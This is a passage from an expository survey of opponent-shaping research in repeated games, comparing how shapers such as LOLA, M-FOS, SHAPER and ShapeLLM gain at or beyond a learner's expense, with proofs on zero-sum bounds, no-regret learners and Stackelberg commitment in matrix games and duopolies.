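Two of the ShapeLLM games, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, are especially comparable because they use the same four payoff numbers. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and defecting against a cooperator gives 4. In the stag hunt, those two payoffs are swapped. The shaper gained about as much in both games, but the learner lost 0.90 in the prisoner's dilemma and gained 2.66 in the stag hunt. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tuned the shaper's learning rate and other training settings separately for each game, so the payoffs were not quite the only difference.

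In the stag hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, which gives the baseline of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. With a shaper, every run ended with both players hunting stag. This stag hunt is fairly easy, though, because hunting stag is the better choice once the other player is more than 1/(1 + 4 − 3) = 50% likely to do the same, compared with 80% or more in the published versions described earlier. The other three methods were not tested on a stag hunt in these papers, so only one method provides evidence here of a mutual gain.

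### Why the prisoner's dilemma gives mixed results

Total surplus rose in every version of the prisoner's dilemma, while the learner gained in some matches and lost in others. Part of the rise comes from the learner's cooperation, which adds to the total even if the shaper always defects. With payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, the learner's cooperation adds 1. SHAPER's dW of 1.1 is only slightly above that, whereas full mutual cooperation would have raised the total by 2.

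With other payoffs, the same exploitation would reduce total surplus. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −4, for example, a defector and a cooperator get a total of 0, while two defectors get 2. None of the prisoner's dilemma matrices listed above has payoffs like these, so the positive dW is partly a result of which games researchers chose.

Lu and colleagues ran two versions of M-FOS that differ only in the algorithm used to train the shaper's network. The learner lost 0.16 against the version trained with PPO and gained 0.29 against the version trained with a genetic algorithm. The main results use the PPO version because it earned the shaper more, although the genetic version created more total surplus. LOLA, which looks only one step ahead, gained less than either version of M-FOS, but its learner gained more than the learner did against either version. In a separate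 comparison, Khan and colleagues tested the Good Shepherd, an earlier shaper that remembers only the previous round. It scored −1.0 and its learner scored −1.3, both well above the −2.0 of two naive learners.

Against the PPO version, the learner scored −2.14, less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. Lu and colleagues attribute this to gradient steps that are too small to reach the best response at once. To test this, they let the learner see the shaper's next strategy and take a thousand gradient steps towards the best response before playing. The shaper's average fell from −0.51 to −0.71, so some of its gain had depended on the learner adapting slowly, but most of it remained.

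The grid-world version shows that the payoff matrix alone does not determine the learner's payoff. Two players move around an eight-by-eight grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and when one catches the other with a beam, they play a prisoner's dilemma. The mix of coins each has collected sets its probability of cooperating. SHAPER left its learner 0.8 worse off in the ordinary repeated game, but in the grid world both players did about four times as well as two naive learners. Khan and colleagues found that SHAPER quickly collected nearly all the coins, especially the defect coins, so the learner was left with cooperate coins and got used to playing with them. A shaper in a matrix game cannot take away one of the learner's options in this way.

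### The Coin Game as a test

The Coin Game is another grid-world dilemma. A red player and a blue player each get 1 point for any coin they take, but when a player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Taking a coin of your own colour therefore adds 1 to the players' combined score, and taking one of the other's colour subtracts 1. If both players take every coin they can, they average 0 points.

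Lu and colleagues' M-FOS gained 40.01 over its baseline in this game, and the learner it shaped lost 28.87. When Khan and colleagues ran M-FOS on a version of the game, the learner gained 2.01. Among other differences between the experiments, Khan and colleagues trained the shaper with evolution strategies, a method related to genetic algorithms, and showed each player the grid centred on its own position.

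Khan and colleagues also give two reasons not to rely on the Coin Game. First, a trained shaper that moves well can pick up every coin before a new learner reaches it, so the learner has little to learn from and the shaper's high score may reflect skill at collecting coins. Second, the current position can reveal what players did earlier. Two players and a coin on the same square almost always means that one player has just gone for the other's coin. A player without memory can use this to punish defection, and the Good Shepherd did about as well as SHAPER. Still, Lu and colleagues found that the learner facing M-FOS came to pick up more coins of its own colour, so shaping probably accounts for some of their result.

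### Matching pennies and chicken

In matching pennies, the transfer from learner to shaper ranges from 0.02 for LOLA to 1.02 for ShapeLLM. The ShapeLLM learner had a learning rate ten times lower in this game than in the others, because at the usual rate, pairs of naive learners settled on fixed moves instead of the even mix. A slower learner may be easier to predict, so the learner's loss might be smaller at the usual rate.

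In chicken, nearly everything the shaper gained also came from the learner. For M-FOS, the total payoff fell by 0.06, which is the effect of about three extra crashes in ten thousand rounds. In ShapeLLM's baseline, each of the ten pairs of naive learners ended with one driver always going straight and the other always swerving. The learners' payoffs averaged 2, but with a 95% margin of error of 0.58.

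The starting point matters so much in chicken that a lopsided result alone does not prove shaping. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one naive learner the running count, it averaged 2.60 and its opponent 1.38. They then changed the letters that stood for the opponent's moves, which made the opponent more likely to go straight at first, and the learner with the count got 1.00 while its opponent got 3.00. The ShapeLLM shaper, by contrast, averaged at least 2.95 against three opponents that started with different habits. Its average fell to 2.77 when the prompt listed the moves in reverse order, because in one of the five runs it never tried going straight and both drivers kept swerving.

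### A shaper with different payoffs

The altered prisoner's dilemma raises the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and changes no other payoffs. The shaper no longer faces a dilemma, because cooperating with a cooperator gives it 6 and defecting gives it 4. The learner still does better to defect in a single round. Two naive learners still ended up defecting, but adding a shaper led to mutual cooperation in all five runs.

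The learner's gain of 1.86 is measured in its original payoffs, but the shaper's gain of 4.88 includes the bonus. The two average scores and the payoff matrix imply that the players cooperated with each other in about 95% of rounds and that the shaper defected against a cooperating learner in about another 4%. With the original payoffs, the shaper would therefore have averaged about 3.0. That makes dS about 2.0, dL 1.86 and dW about 3.9, close to an even split of the surplus.

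With its original payoffs, the same kind of shaper earned 3.96 by exploiting the learner. This is more than the 3.0 it gets from an even split, so the even split came from the new payoffs. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered giving the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs. They rejected this because, at equilibrium, the shaper would cooperate while the learner defected, giving the learner more than its share.

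### When the scores were taken

The accounting above assumes that the learner has settled, but the experiments differ on this. Lu and colleagues scored their matches while the learner was still taking its 100 gradient steps. Khan and colleagues kept the trained shaper fixed, paired it with new learners that kept learning (20 in the matrix games and 100 in the grid worlds), and reported scores once the payoffs had levelled off. In the grid-world prisoner's dilemma, they also let the learners adapt for 1,000 episodes, and both players still did about as well (21.94 for the shaper and 22.40 for the learner).

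Garcia Segura and colleagues stopped training both models before having each pair play 100 games of 20 rounds. The learner could therefore no longer adapt, even though always defecting would have earned it at least 1 instead of 0.10. The shaper was also still slowly reducing its own cooperation towards the end of training, so the learner's score might not have settled at 0.10. Longer games of 50 and 100 rounds gave almost the same scores, but the learner was fixed in those too.

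SHAPER's result is stronger evidence than ShapeLLM's that a naive learner can stay in a bad position. Its learner was still updating when it averaged −2.8, well below the −2 it could have guaranteed itself. ShapeLLM's evidence is also weaker because each shaper was scored with the learner it had trained with, whereas SHAPER was tested with new learners.

### Replications and larger models

Lu and colleagues tested LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma and got scores within 0.02 of both of Foerster and colleagues' scores. When Khan and colleagues ran M-FOS in the same game, the learner again lost, but by 0.3 instead of 0.16. These checks are not fully independent, because Jakob Foerster is an author of all three papers.

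The best evidence of ShapeLLM's robustness is in the original paper. Each main result is an average over five training runs, and the shaper also exploited learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. When the prompt showed the prisoner's dilemma payoffs as a table, the shaper's average payoff dropped from 3.96 to 3.50 and the learner's rose from 0.10 to 0.53, so the learner still lost, but only about half as much.

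All of these tests used the same two-billion-parameter model. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would be harder to exploit or better at shaping others. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes ShapeLLM but aims instead to train agents that reach mutually beneficial outcomes and cannot be exploited.

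## Can a shaper gain in a zero-sum game other than at the learner's expense?

In a zero-sum game the shaper's gain is the learner's loss, because the shared part of the payoffs is 0 in every cell. The same holds if the two payoffs add up to any fixed number C in every cell, as when two kiosks compete for the same 100 customers. Over any stretch of play, let f_ij be the share of rounds that end in row i and column j. The players' average payoffs then add up to

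$$\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,(A_{ij} + B_{ij}) = C \sum_{i,j} f_{ij} = C.$$

The baseline payoffs also add up to C, so dS = −dL. The proof doesn't assume anything about how the shares f came about, so it covers strategies with memory, random play and the rounds in which the learner is still adapting. A shaper who plans further ahead can change the shares, but the two payoffs still add up to C.

The proof assumes that both players weight the rounds alike. Suppose the learner counts tomorrow's points at half their value and the shaper counts them in full. If the learner wins 1 point from the shaper today and loses 1.5 to her tomorrow, he gains 0.25 by his weighting and she gains 0.5 by hers. The proof also assumes two players. With three or more, two of them can gain together at the expense of the rest.

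### Games that are zero-sum after rescaling

A two-player game is adversarial if one player prefers an outcome to another exactly when the other player has the opposite preference, including outcomes of random play. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024) proves that in every such game the learner's payoff is −α times the shaper's plus a constant β, with α positive. This holds because payoffs average over random play, so two payoff functions that rank all the mixtures alike can differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. Multiplying the shaper's payoffs by α and subtracting β then makes the game zero-sum. Many authors call these games strictly competitive, and *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) credits Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou with formally proving the same result in 2009.

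It follows that dL = −α dS, so the learner loses whenever the shaper gains. The total changes by (1 − α) dS, which can be positive or negative depending on the units, as in the earlier rescaling examples.

The condition on random play matters because a game can leave room to create surplus even when the players rank its outcomes in opposite orders. For example, a game might have three outcomes worth (2, 0), (1, 1.5) and (0, 2) to the shaper and the learner. An even gamble between the first and the last is worth (1, 1) on average. Moving from that gamble to the middle outcome gives the learner half a point and leaves the shaper's payoff unchanged.

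A wider class of games shares only its equilibria with zero-sum games. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) defines this class by letting the constant added to a player's payoff depend on the other player's action. For instance, suppose each player in matching pennies gets a bonus of 1 whenever the other shows heads. Neither player controls their own bonus, so the best responses stay the same, and two players who toss fair coins now average 0.5 each. Now suppose the shaper, who wins when the coins match, shows heads in 49% of rounds. The learner's best response is to show heads every time. The shaper then averages −0.02 from the coins and 1 from the bonus, or 0.98, and the learner averages 0.02 + 0.49 = 0.51. Both get more than the 0.5 they averaged with fair coins.

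*On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* observes that common learning rules, with suitable step sizes, behave in such games exactly as they would in a hidden zero-sum game. The learner in the example therefore adapts as he would in ordinary matching pennies, where the shaper would lose 0.02 a round with the same play.

### How much a no-regret learner can lose

In a zero-sum game, a shaper can gain only at the learner's expense, so the only open question is how much she can gain. A natural baseline is the game's *value*, the highest average payoff she can guarantee herself whatever the learner does. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that the learner can also prevent her from averaging more than this, so the value equals the Stackelberg value, which is 0 in matching pennies.

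Deng and colleagues prove that against a no-regret learner the shaper's total over T rounds is at most VT + o(T), where V is the value. Their proof has three steps:

1. Count how often the shaper played each of her actions over the whole run, and treat these frequencies as a single mixed strategy.
2. The learner's regret is small, so his total is at least what his best single action would have earned against those frequencies, minus o(T).
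3. The two payoffs add up to C in every round, so the shaper's total is at most what those frequencies would earn her against his best reply, plus o(T). No mixed strategy earns more than V a round against a best reply.

The order of the shaper's moves drops out in the first step, so timing can only affect the o(T) term. The theorem holds even if she adapts her moves to what the learner does.

By the same argument, lopsided play lowers what the shaper can win. If she shows heads in 60% of 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, a learner who always showed tails would win 6,000 rounds and lose 4,000. The shaper's total is therefore at most −2,000 plus the learner's regret. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives the general rule that the shaper's surplus over the game's value equals the learner's regret minus the amount by which the guaranteed payoff of the shaper's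 average strategy falls short of that value. She can depart from her safe strategy in individual rounds, but over a long run the departures have to cancel out.

In games that are not zero-sum, the learner's regret puts no such ceiling on the shaper's payoff.

### The bound for multiplicative weights

The size of the o(T) term depends on the learning rule. Under one standard rule, *multiplicative weights*, the learner keeps a score for each of his m actions, equal to the total payoff that action would have earned so far, and plays each action with probability proportional to exp(η × score). A larger step size η makes him react faster.

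Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, study this rule in continuous time, where the learner adjusts at every instant. Let u_i be the shaper's average payoff against the learner's action i over the whole run. Her total is exactly

$$R = \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln m - \ln \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-\eta T u_i}\right].$$

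The formula works because the learner's payoff at each instant equals the rate at which the quantity (1/η) ln Σ exp(η × score) rises, and the shaper's payoff is the reverse. Only the start and the end of the run count. At the start all scores are 0, which gives ln(m)/η. At the end the sum is at least as large as its largest term, which belongs to the learner's best action, and the u_i of that action is at most the value V. Hence

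$$R \le VT + \frac{\ln m}{\eta}.$$

With two actions, a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the shaper can earn at most 0.693/0.01 ≈ 69 points above the value of the game, or about 0.007 a round. The formula depends only on her average play, so she can do no better than to play one fixed mixed strategy throughout.

In many games the shaper cannot reach this ceiling. Assos and colleagues show that when ηT is large she can earn at least ln(m/k)/η above the value, where k is the smallest number of best replies that any of her safe strategies leaves the learner. In matching pennies her only safe strategy is to play each action with probability 1/2. Both of the learner's actions are best replies to it, so this lower bound is ln(1)/η = 0. In continuous time, 0 is also the most she can earn.

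The shaper earns more when play is in separate rounds, because the learner cannot react until a round is over. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the extra is at most ηT/2, or 50 points in the example. Matching pennies almost reaches this limit. The shaper alternates tails and heads. When she shows tails, the learner is at 50–50 and she earns 0 on average. He then plays heads with probability 0.505, she shows heads, and she earns 0.01 on average. His scores for heads and tails are now equal again, so he returns to 50–50. Over 10,000 rounds she collects 5,000 × 0.01 = 50 points, or 0.005 a round.

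The learner can choose his step size to limit his loss. The sum ln(m)/η + ηT/2 is smallest at η = √(2 ln(m)/T), where it equals √(2T ln m). With two actions this is about 118 points over 10,000 rounds and 1,177 over a million, so the loss per round falls from 0.012 to 0.0012.

### Passive and active surplus in rock-paper-scissors

*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the analysis to Follow-the-Regularized-Leader, a family of learning rules that pick the mixed strategy with the best past score after subtracting a penalty. The rules differ in the shape of the penalty, and the family includes multiplicative weights and a version of gradient ascent. Across the family, the shaper's surplus above the value of the game has two sources.

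*Passive surplus* comes from the time the learner takes to drop bad actions. It is proportional to 1/η and to the number of actions that are not best replies to the shaper's safe strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the safe strategy is to play each action with equal probability. All three of the learner's actions average 0 against it, so the learner has no bad actions to drop and there is no passive surplus.

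Now suppose the learner can also forfeit the round and lose 1 point. A learner who uses multiplicative weights has not yet learned to avoid this, so he forfeits a quarter of the time at first. With a step size of 0.01, he still forfeits about 1.6% of the time after 300 rounds. By the formula above, the shaper gains ln(4/3)/0.01 ≈ 29 points in total, which is within the range of 25 to 33 given by Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's general bounds for this case.

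Shaping does not cause this 29-point transfer. A naive learner in the shaper's place who started from the even mix would gain equally from a forfeit whichever action he played, so he would have no reason to change his mix and would collect the same 29 points. Measured against two naive learners, dS is therefore 0. The value of a game is a good baseline for measuring how much a learner loses, but a poor one for measuring how much of that loss the shaper caused.

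*Active surplus* comes from the learner's delayed reactions, and it grows in proportion to ηT. The shaper can earn it in ordinary rock-paper-scissors by cycling through rock, scissors and paper. The table shows one cycle at a step size of 0.01.

| Round | Learner's scores (rock, paper, scissors) | Learner's mix | Shaper plays | Shaper's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | Rock | 0 |
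| 2 | 0, +1, −1 | 33.3%, 33.7%, 33.0% | Scissors | +0.0033 |
| 3 | +1, 0, −1 | 33.7%, 33.3%, 33.0% | Paper | +0.0067 |

After round 3 all the scores are back at 0 and the cycle can start again. The shaper earns 0.01 every three rounds, or about 33 points over 10,000 rounds. Two naive learners who both start from the even mix would stay there and average 0, so these points come from how the shaper plays.

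Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis construct a similar trap for games in general, by alternating between two mixed strategies whose average is the safe one. They prove that it works with high probability when the payoffs are random numbers between −1 and 1. The guaranteed gain grows at the right rate but is very small. For a three-by-three game and a learner using multiplicative weights, it is less than a ten-thousandth of a point over these 10,000 rounds, and the guaranteed probability of achieving it is only about 59%. The actual gain can be far higher in a particular game, as the 33 points in rock-paper-scissors show.

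The learner cannot avoid both kinds of loss by changing his step size η. A small η makes him slow to drop bad actions, and a large one makes his reactions bigger and easier to exploit. The choice of penalty makes some difference. With the penalty behind gradient ascent, he stops playing a bad action after a finite time, whereas with multiplicative weights he never quite stops, and the loss he takes in approaching a best reply keeps growing as he gets closer.

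### How much planning the shaper needs

The shaper in these results knows the payoffs and the learner's rule, but she may still have trouble computing the best plan. In continuous time, Assos and colleagues reduce the problem to minimising a convex function, which standard methods can do quickly. Their estimate of the running time did not grow with the length of the game. *No Coin Left Behind* corrects it to one that, at a given step size, grows with the square of the number of rounds.

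*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives a simpler strategy for play in separate rounds, in which the shaper always plays the single action that does best against the learner's current mix. Each of these actions earns at least the value, and no plan can earn more than the value plus the learner's regret, so the strategy falls short of the best plan by at most the regret. The paper also shows that sequences of unmixed actions can keep both passive and active surplus, apart from small rounding losses. In general-sum games, by contrast, no efficient method can guarantee coming within a small fixed loss per round of the best plan unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

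In rock-paper-scissors, the recipe produces the cycle in the table if the shaper opens with rock. Scissors is the best reply to the learner's mix in round 2, slightly better than paper, and paper is the best reply in round 3. A player who follows the recipe only needs to predict the learner's next mix. She never considers how a move will affect what he does later, so by the definition used here she isn't shaping him. Foresight can add to her gain, but never by more than his regret.

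### Noise in what the learner sees

These calculations assume that the learner sees every payoff exactly. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* opens with a goalkeeper who decides where to dive from a penalty taker's record, and a real goalkeeper would rely partly on unreliable scouting reports. In the paper's model, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis add random errors to the learner's scores and shrink his step size over time in proportion to t^(−ρ), with ρ between 0 and 1. The shaper knows the learner's rule but never sees the errors.

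A shrinking step size alone nearly removes passive surplus. Under multiplicative weights, a shaper who repeats one fixed strategy earns at most a constant total surplus, however long the game lasts. Alternating play still earns an active surplus on the order of T^(1−ρ), both without noise and when the errors are new in each round and unbiased.

Errors that accumulate matter more, because after t rounds they have distorted the scores by about √t. Multiplying by the step size makes the distortion grow or shrink like t^(1/2 − ρ). Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis simulated 5,000 runs of rock-paper-scissors, each a million rounds long, in which the shaper always played the even mix. When the step size shrank fast (ρ above 1/2), the learner ended near the even mix. At ρ = 1/2, the runs ended in widely scattered mixes. When the step size shrank slowly (ρ below 1/2), the learner played one action almost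 exclusively by the end, and which action depended on the errors.

A learner in that last position is hard to move, since a small change in his scores barely affects what he plays. In matching pennies this cuts the gain from alternating to the order of √T. With ρ = 1/4, for example, the gain would grow like T^(3/4) without noise. At 10,000 rounds that is 1,000, compared with 100 for √T, ignoring constant factors that may differ. Noise therefore reduces the learner's loss somewhat here but doesn't eliminate it.

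Noise can also give the shaper a new way to gain. Suppose the errors lead the learner to play rock 40% of the time on average and the other two actions 30% each. Paper then earns 0.1 a round against his average mix. If the shaper always played paper, the learner would soon switch to scissors, so she leans towards paper only slightly, and less and less over time. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that this earns her on the order of 1/η, where η is the final step size, or √T when ρ = 1/2. But she has to know his long-run average mix quite accurately, and she gains nothing this way if that mix is even.

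### Why trained shapers take far more

In matching pennies, M-FOS took 0.20 a round from its learner, SHAPER took 0.9 and ShapeLLM took 1.02. Against a learner with two actions and a well-chosen step size, the bounds above limit the shaper's gain to about 0.012 a round over 10,000 rounds and 0.12 a round over 100 rounds.

The learners in these experiments are not guaranteed to be no-regret learners. In matching pennies, always showing heads and always showing tails earn opposite amounts against any sequence of coins, so at least one of them earns 0 or more. A learner who loses 0.9 a round therefore has an average regret of at least 0.9. A no-regret learner's average regret must shrink towards zero, but the learner facing SHAPER was still updating when its losses levelled off at 0.9 a round.

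Gradient steps come with a guarantee when the payoff is a linear function of the learner's strategy and the step size suits the length of the run. These experiments were not designed to meet either condition. In Lu and colleagues' matching pennies, the payoff over the repeated game is not linear in the learner's five probabilities, and the learner takes only 100 steps. Large steps hurt the learner even in the simple version of the game. A learner that uses multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.5 loses 0.23 a round to a shaper that just alternates heads and tails, slightly more than the learner lost to M-FOS.

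ShapeLLM's learner could not adapt during scoring because Garcia Segura and colleagues had already stopped its training. Any of these learners could have kept its average loss at zero by ignoring the shaper and tossing a fair coin.

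## Does the follower gain or lose when the other player commits first?

In a zero-sum game, committing first to the safe mix changes neither player's average payoff. In other games, committing first can raise the leader's payoff. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that in a two-player game with finitely many actions, a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy and chooses well earns at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, apart from complications caused by ties.

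The proof starts from any Nash equilibrium and lets the leader commit to the strategy she plays in it. The follower may mix several actions in that equilibrium, but each is a best response to her strategy. Her equilibrium payoff is an average over those actions, so at least one of them gives her that payoff or more. If he is indifferent between them, she can shift her probabilities slightly to make that action his only best response, and the shift can lower her payoff by as little as she likes.

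The theorem also covers correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player their own action, and neither player gains by disobeying. Each action recommended to the follower is a best response to the probabilities of the leader's actions given that recommendation. The leader's payoff in the equilibrium is an average over the follower's possible recommendations, so she picks the recommendation that is best for her and commits to the corresponding probabilities.

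The small shift fails if two of the follower's actions always give him the same payoff, because then nothing the leader does can make him prefer one to the other. Her possible payoffs may then form an interval whose lower end is at least her lowest Nash equilibrium payoff and whose upper end is at least her highest Nash or correlated equilibrium payoff. Von Stengel and Zamir find that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players.

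The leader also needs to be able to randomize. In matching pennies, a leader who commits to heads loses every round, while one who commits to flipping a fair coin averages 0.

The proof uses the follower's payoffs only to determine his best responses, so the theorem doesn't show whether he ends up better or worse off. In general, he can count only on the payoff he could guarantee himself whatever the leader does.

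### Commitment in the five matrix games

The table gives the result of each of the five games when the row player commits to her best strategy for a single round. The leader's payoff comes first in each pair.

| Game | Leader commits to | Follower's response | Payoffs | Equilibria without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch game | Sun | Sun | 2, 2 | 2, 2; 1, 1; 0.67, 0.67 |
| Stag hunt | Stag | Stag | 4, 4 | 4, 4; 2, 2; 2.67, 2.67 |
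| Chicken | Straight | Swerve | +1, −1 | +1, −1; −1, +1; −0.01, −0.01 |
| Matching pennies | Fair coin | Either | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the first three games, the leader can choose their favourite equilibrium by committing first. In the lunch game and the stag hunt, that equilibrium is also the follower's favourite, so he does at least as well as he would have in any other. In chicken it is his least favourite, so he loses unless the players would have reached it anyway.

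*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves a general rule behind these cases. In a game without ties, if the leader's best commitment is a single action, that action and the follower's response form a Nash equilibrium. The follower therefore receives one of his Nash equilibrium payoffs, and he can lose only relative to another equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the leader gains nothing by committing to a fixed probability of cooperating. To gain, she needs to commit to a response rule, which makes her action depend on the follower's. If she commits to cooperating when he cooperates and defecting when he defects, he gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. He therefore cooperates, and both players gain 2 over mutual defection.

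She can earn more with a different rule. He does better by cooperating than under mutual defection as long as she cooperates in return more than a third of the time. She can therefore promise to cooperate only 34% of the time when he cooperates, and to defect whenever he defects. He then earns 1.02 and she earns 4.32. The follower still gains from her ability to commit, but she decides how much, and the gain can be almost nothing.

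### When the best commitment is a mix

In Conitzer's example from the first section, the leader does best by mixing Up and Down.

| Commitment | Follower's response | Leader | Follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Down | Right | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Up 49%, Down 51% | Right | 2.49 | 0.51 | 3 |

Committing to Down raises the players' total payoff by 1, and the leader gets all of it. Mixing in some probability of Up doesn't raise the total further, but it transfers as much as half a point from the follower to the leader. Compared with no commitment, the leader gains 1.49 from the mix and the follower loses 0.49 (dS = 1.49, dL = −0.49), so the mix both creates value and transfers it.

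When each player has two actions and there are no ties, the follower suffers this kind of loss, a payoff below what he gets in any Nash equilibrium, only under special conditions. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* shows that the leader must have an action that is always worse for her than the other, and that some mix of the two must make the follower indifferent between his actions while paying her more than the equilibrium does. He then loses if her worse action would lower his payoff from his equilibrium response, as in Conitzer's game, where Down would cut his payoff from Left from 1 to 0.

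Randomizing can also help both players. In the traveler's dilemma, two travelers each claim an amount between 2 and 100. Each receives the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the lower claimant receives 2 extra and the higher claimant 2 less. Claiming 1 less than the other traveler is the best response to any claim above 2, so the only Nash equilibrium has both claiming 2.

Suppose the leader commits to claiming 100 with probability 51% and 97 with probability 49%. The follower's best response is 99, which earns him 98.06 on average. No other claim would earn him more than 98.02. The leader averages 97.98. Her commitment raises both players' payoffs by about 96. The same paper finds that the two travellers receive equal payoffs at the leader's best commitment.

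### Quantities and prices in a market with two firms

Economists have studied followers most closely in duopolies, markets with two firms. In Cournot competition, both firms sell the same product and choose how much to produce. In suitable units of money and output, the price minus the unit cost is 1 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the two quantities. Each firm's profit is its quantity times this margin.

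1. The best response to a rival who produces q is (1 − q)/2, because a larger rival output lowers the price and makes further production less worthwhile.
2. If both firms choose at once, each produces 1/3. The margin is 1/3 and each earns 1/9.
3. A leader who produces q₁ knows that the follower will produce (1 − q₁)/2, so her profit is q₁(1 − q₁)/2. It is largest at q₁ = 1/2.
4. The follower then produces 1/4. The margin falls to 1/4, and the leader earns 1/8 and the follower 1/16.

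The leader commits to a single quantity, but that quantity and the follower's response don't form a Nash equilibrium. The rule for single actions covers only games with finitely many actions. A firm that can choose any quantity can shift its rival's response in small steps without randomizing.

Buyers gain from the commitment because total output rises from 2/3 to 3/4 and the price falls. Their surplus, the most they would have paid minus what they do pay, rises from 2/9 to 9/32. The firms' combined profit falls by less, from 2/9 to 3/16, so total welfare rises from 4/9 to 15/32.

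The outcome is different when firms compete on price and their products are not identical. Suppose production costs nothing and each firm sells 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. A firm's best response to a rival's price p is 1/2 + p/4, so when one firm raises its price, the other does too. If both choose at once, each charges 0.667. If one commits first, it charges 0.714 and the follower charges 0.679.

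| | Leader's profit | Follower's profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities, chosen at once | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| Quantities, one firm leads | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.469 |
| Prices, chosen at once | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.889 | 1.778 |
| Prices, one firm leads | 0.446 | 0.460 | 0.850 | 1.757 |

Quantity leadership is a wasteful transfer between the two firms, since the follower loses 0.049 and the leader gains only 0.014. Price leadership benefits both firms, and the follower gains about eight times as much as the leader. Counting buyers as well reverses which kind of leadership creates value overall. Buyers gain 0.059 from quantity leadership, more than the firms lose together, but they lose 0.039 from price leadership, more than the firms gain together.

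In a wide class of two-firm markets, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would if both firms chose at once, according to von Stengel (2010), *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*. The result holds if the firms are interchangeable, the game has only one symmetric Nash equilibrium, and the payoff of a firm that best-responds either always rises or always falls as its rival's choice increases.

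The reasoning is short if we take the case of prices, where a firm that best-responds earns more the higher its rival's price.

- If the leader chose a price below the equilibrium, the follower would earn less than at the equilibrium.
- If she chooses a price above it, his best response is lower than her price, because his best-response curve crosses the line of equal prices only once. She earns no more than she would by best-responding to his price. Since his price is lower than hers, that is less than he earns by best-responding to hers.

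The same argument works for quantities with the directions reversed. Two firms can therefore find it hard to agree on who should move first, because each wants to lead when they choose quantities and to follow when they choose prices. So a firm that shapes a learning rival by keeping its own price high gains, but the rival gains more.

### A follower with different priorities

The firms in von Stengel's result are interchangeable. When players value things differently, the follower can gain or lose in the same game, depending on how strong the leader is. In Colonel Blotto games, two players divide limited budgets between several battlefields. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2024) study the version in which each player wins a share of every battlefield in proportion to their spending there. The leader commits to a fixed division of her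 budget.

In their example, the leader values the first battlefield at 1 and the second at 5, and the follower values them at 1 and 0.5. The follower has a budget of 1.

| Leader's budget | Order of play | Leader's spending | Follower's spending | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | At once | 0.025, 0.475 | 0.340, 0.660 | 2.161, 1.223 |
| 0.5 | Leader first | 0.136, 0.364 | 0.559, 0.441 | 2.458, 1.079 |
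| 2 | At once | 0.667, 1.333 | 0.833, 0.167 | 4.889, 0.611 |
| 2 | Leader first | 0.543, 1.457 | 0.847, 0.153 | 4.915, 0.657 |

A poor leader commits to spending more on the first battlefield, which she hardly cares about, to draw the follower's money there. The follower values that battlefield most, so he moves money to defend it. She then wins a larger share of the second battlefield even though she spends less on it than before, and his payoff falls by 0.144.

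A rich leader does the opposite, moving money from the first battlefield to the second, so the follower keeps 61% of the battlefield he prefers instead of 56%. Both players gain, and the follower gains more, at least if a point is worth the same to both. Liu and colleagues show that commitment changes nothing at one budget ratio in between.

Committing first also changes nothing if the players' values differ by the same factor on every battlefield. The game is then zero-sum after rescaling, and the follower has no separate priorities that the leader could serve or exploit by committing.

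### When the follower sees only a sample

So far the follower has known the leader's exact strategy. In practice, a mixed commitment is hard to show, because other players see only the leader's action in each round. Conitzer points out that the leader would not benefit from tossing her coin first and letting the follower see the result. In his game, the follower would choose Left after Up and Right after Down, and the leader would average 1.5 instead of almost 2.5.

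In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) study a follower who sees a limited number of the leader's past moves and best-responds to the frequencies in that sample. They find that the leader's best mixed commitment is usually fragile, because it makes the follower only just willing to respond as she wants. In one of their examples, the leader plays her first action with probability p. She earns p if the follower believes p is at most 1/2, and −p if he believes it is higher. Her best commitment is p = 1/2, which would earn her 1/2 if the follower knew it exactly. If he sees an odd number of moves, he overestimates p half the time, so she averages 0.

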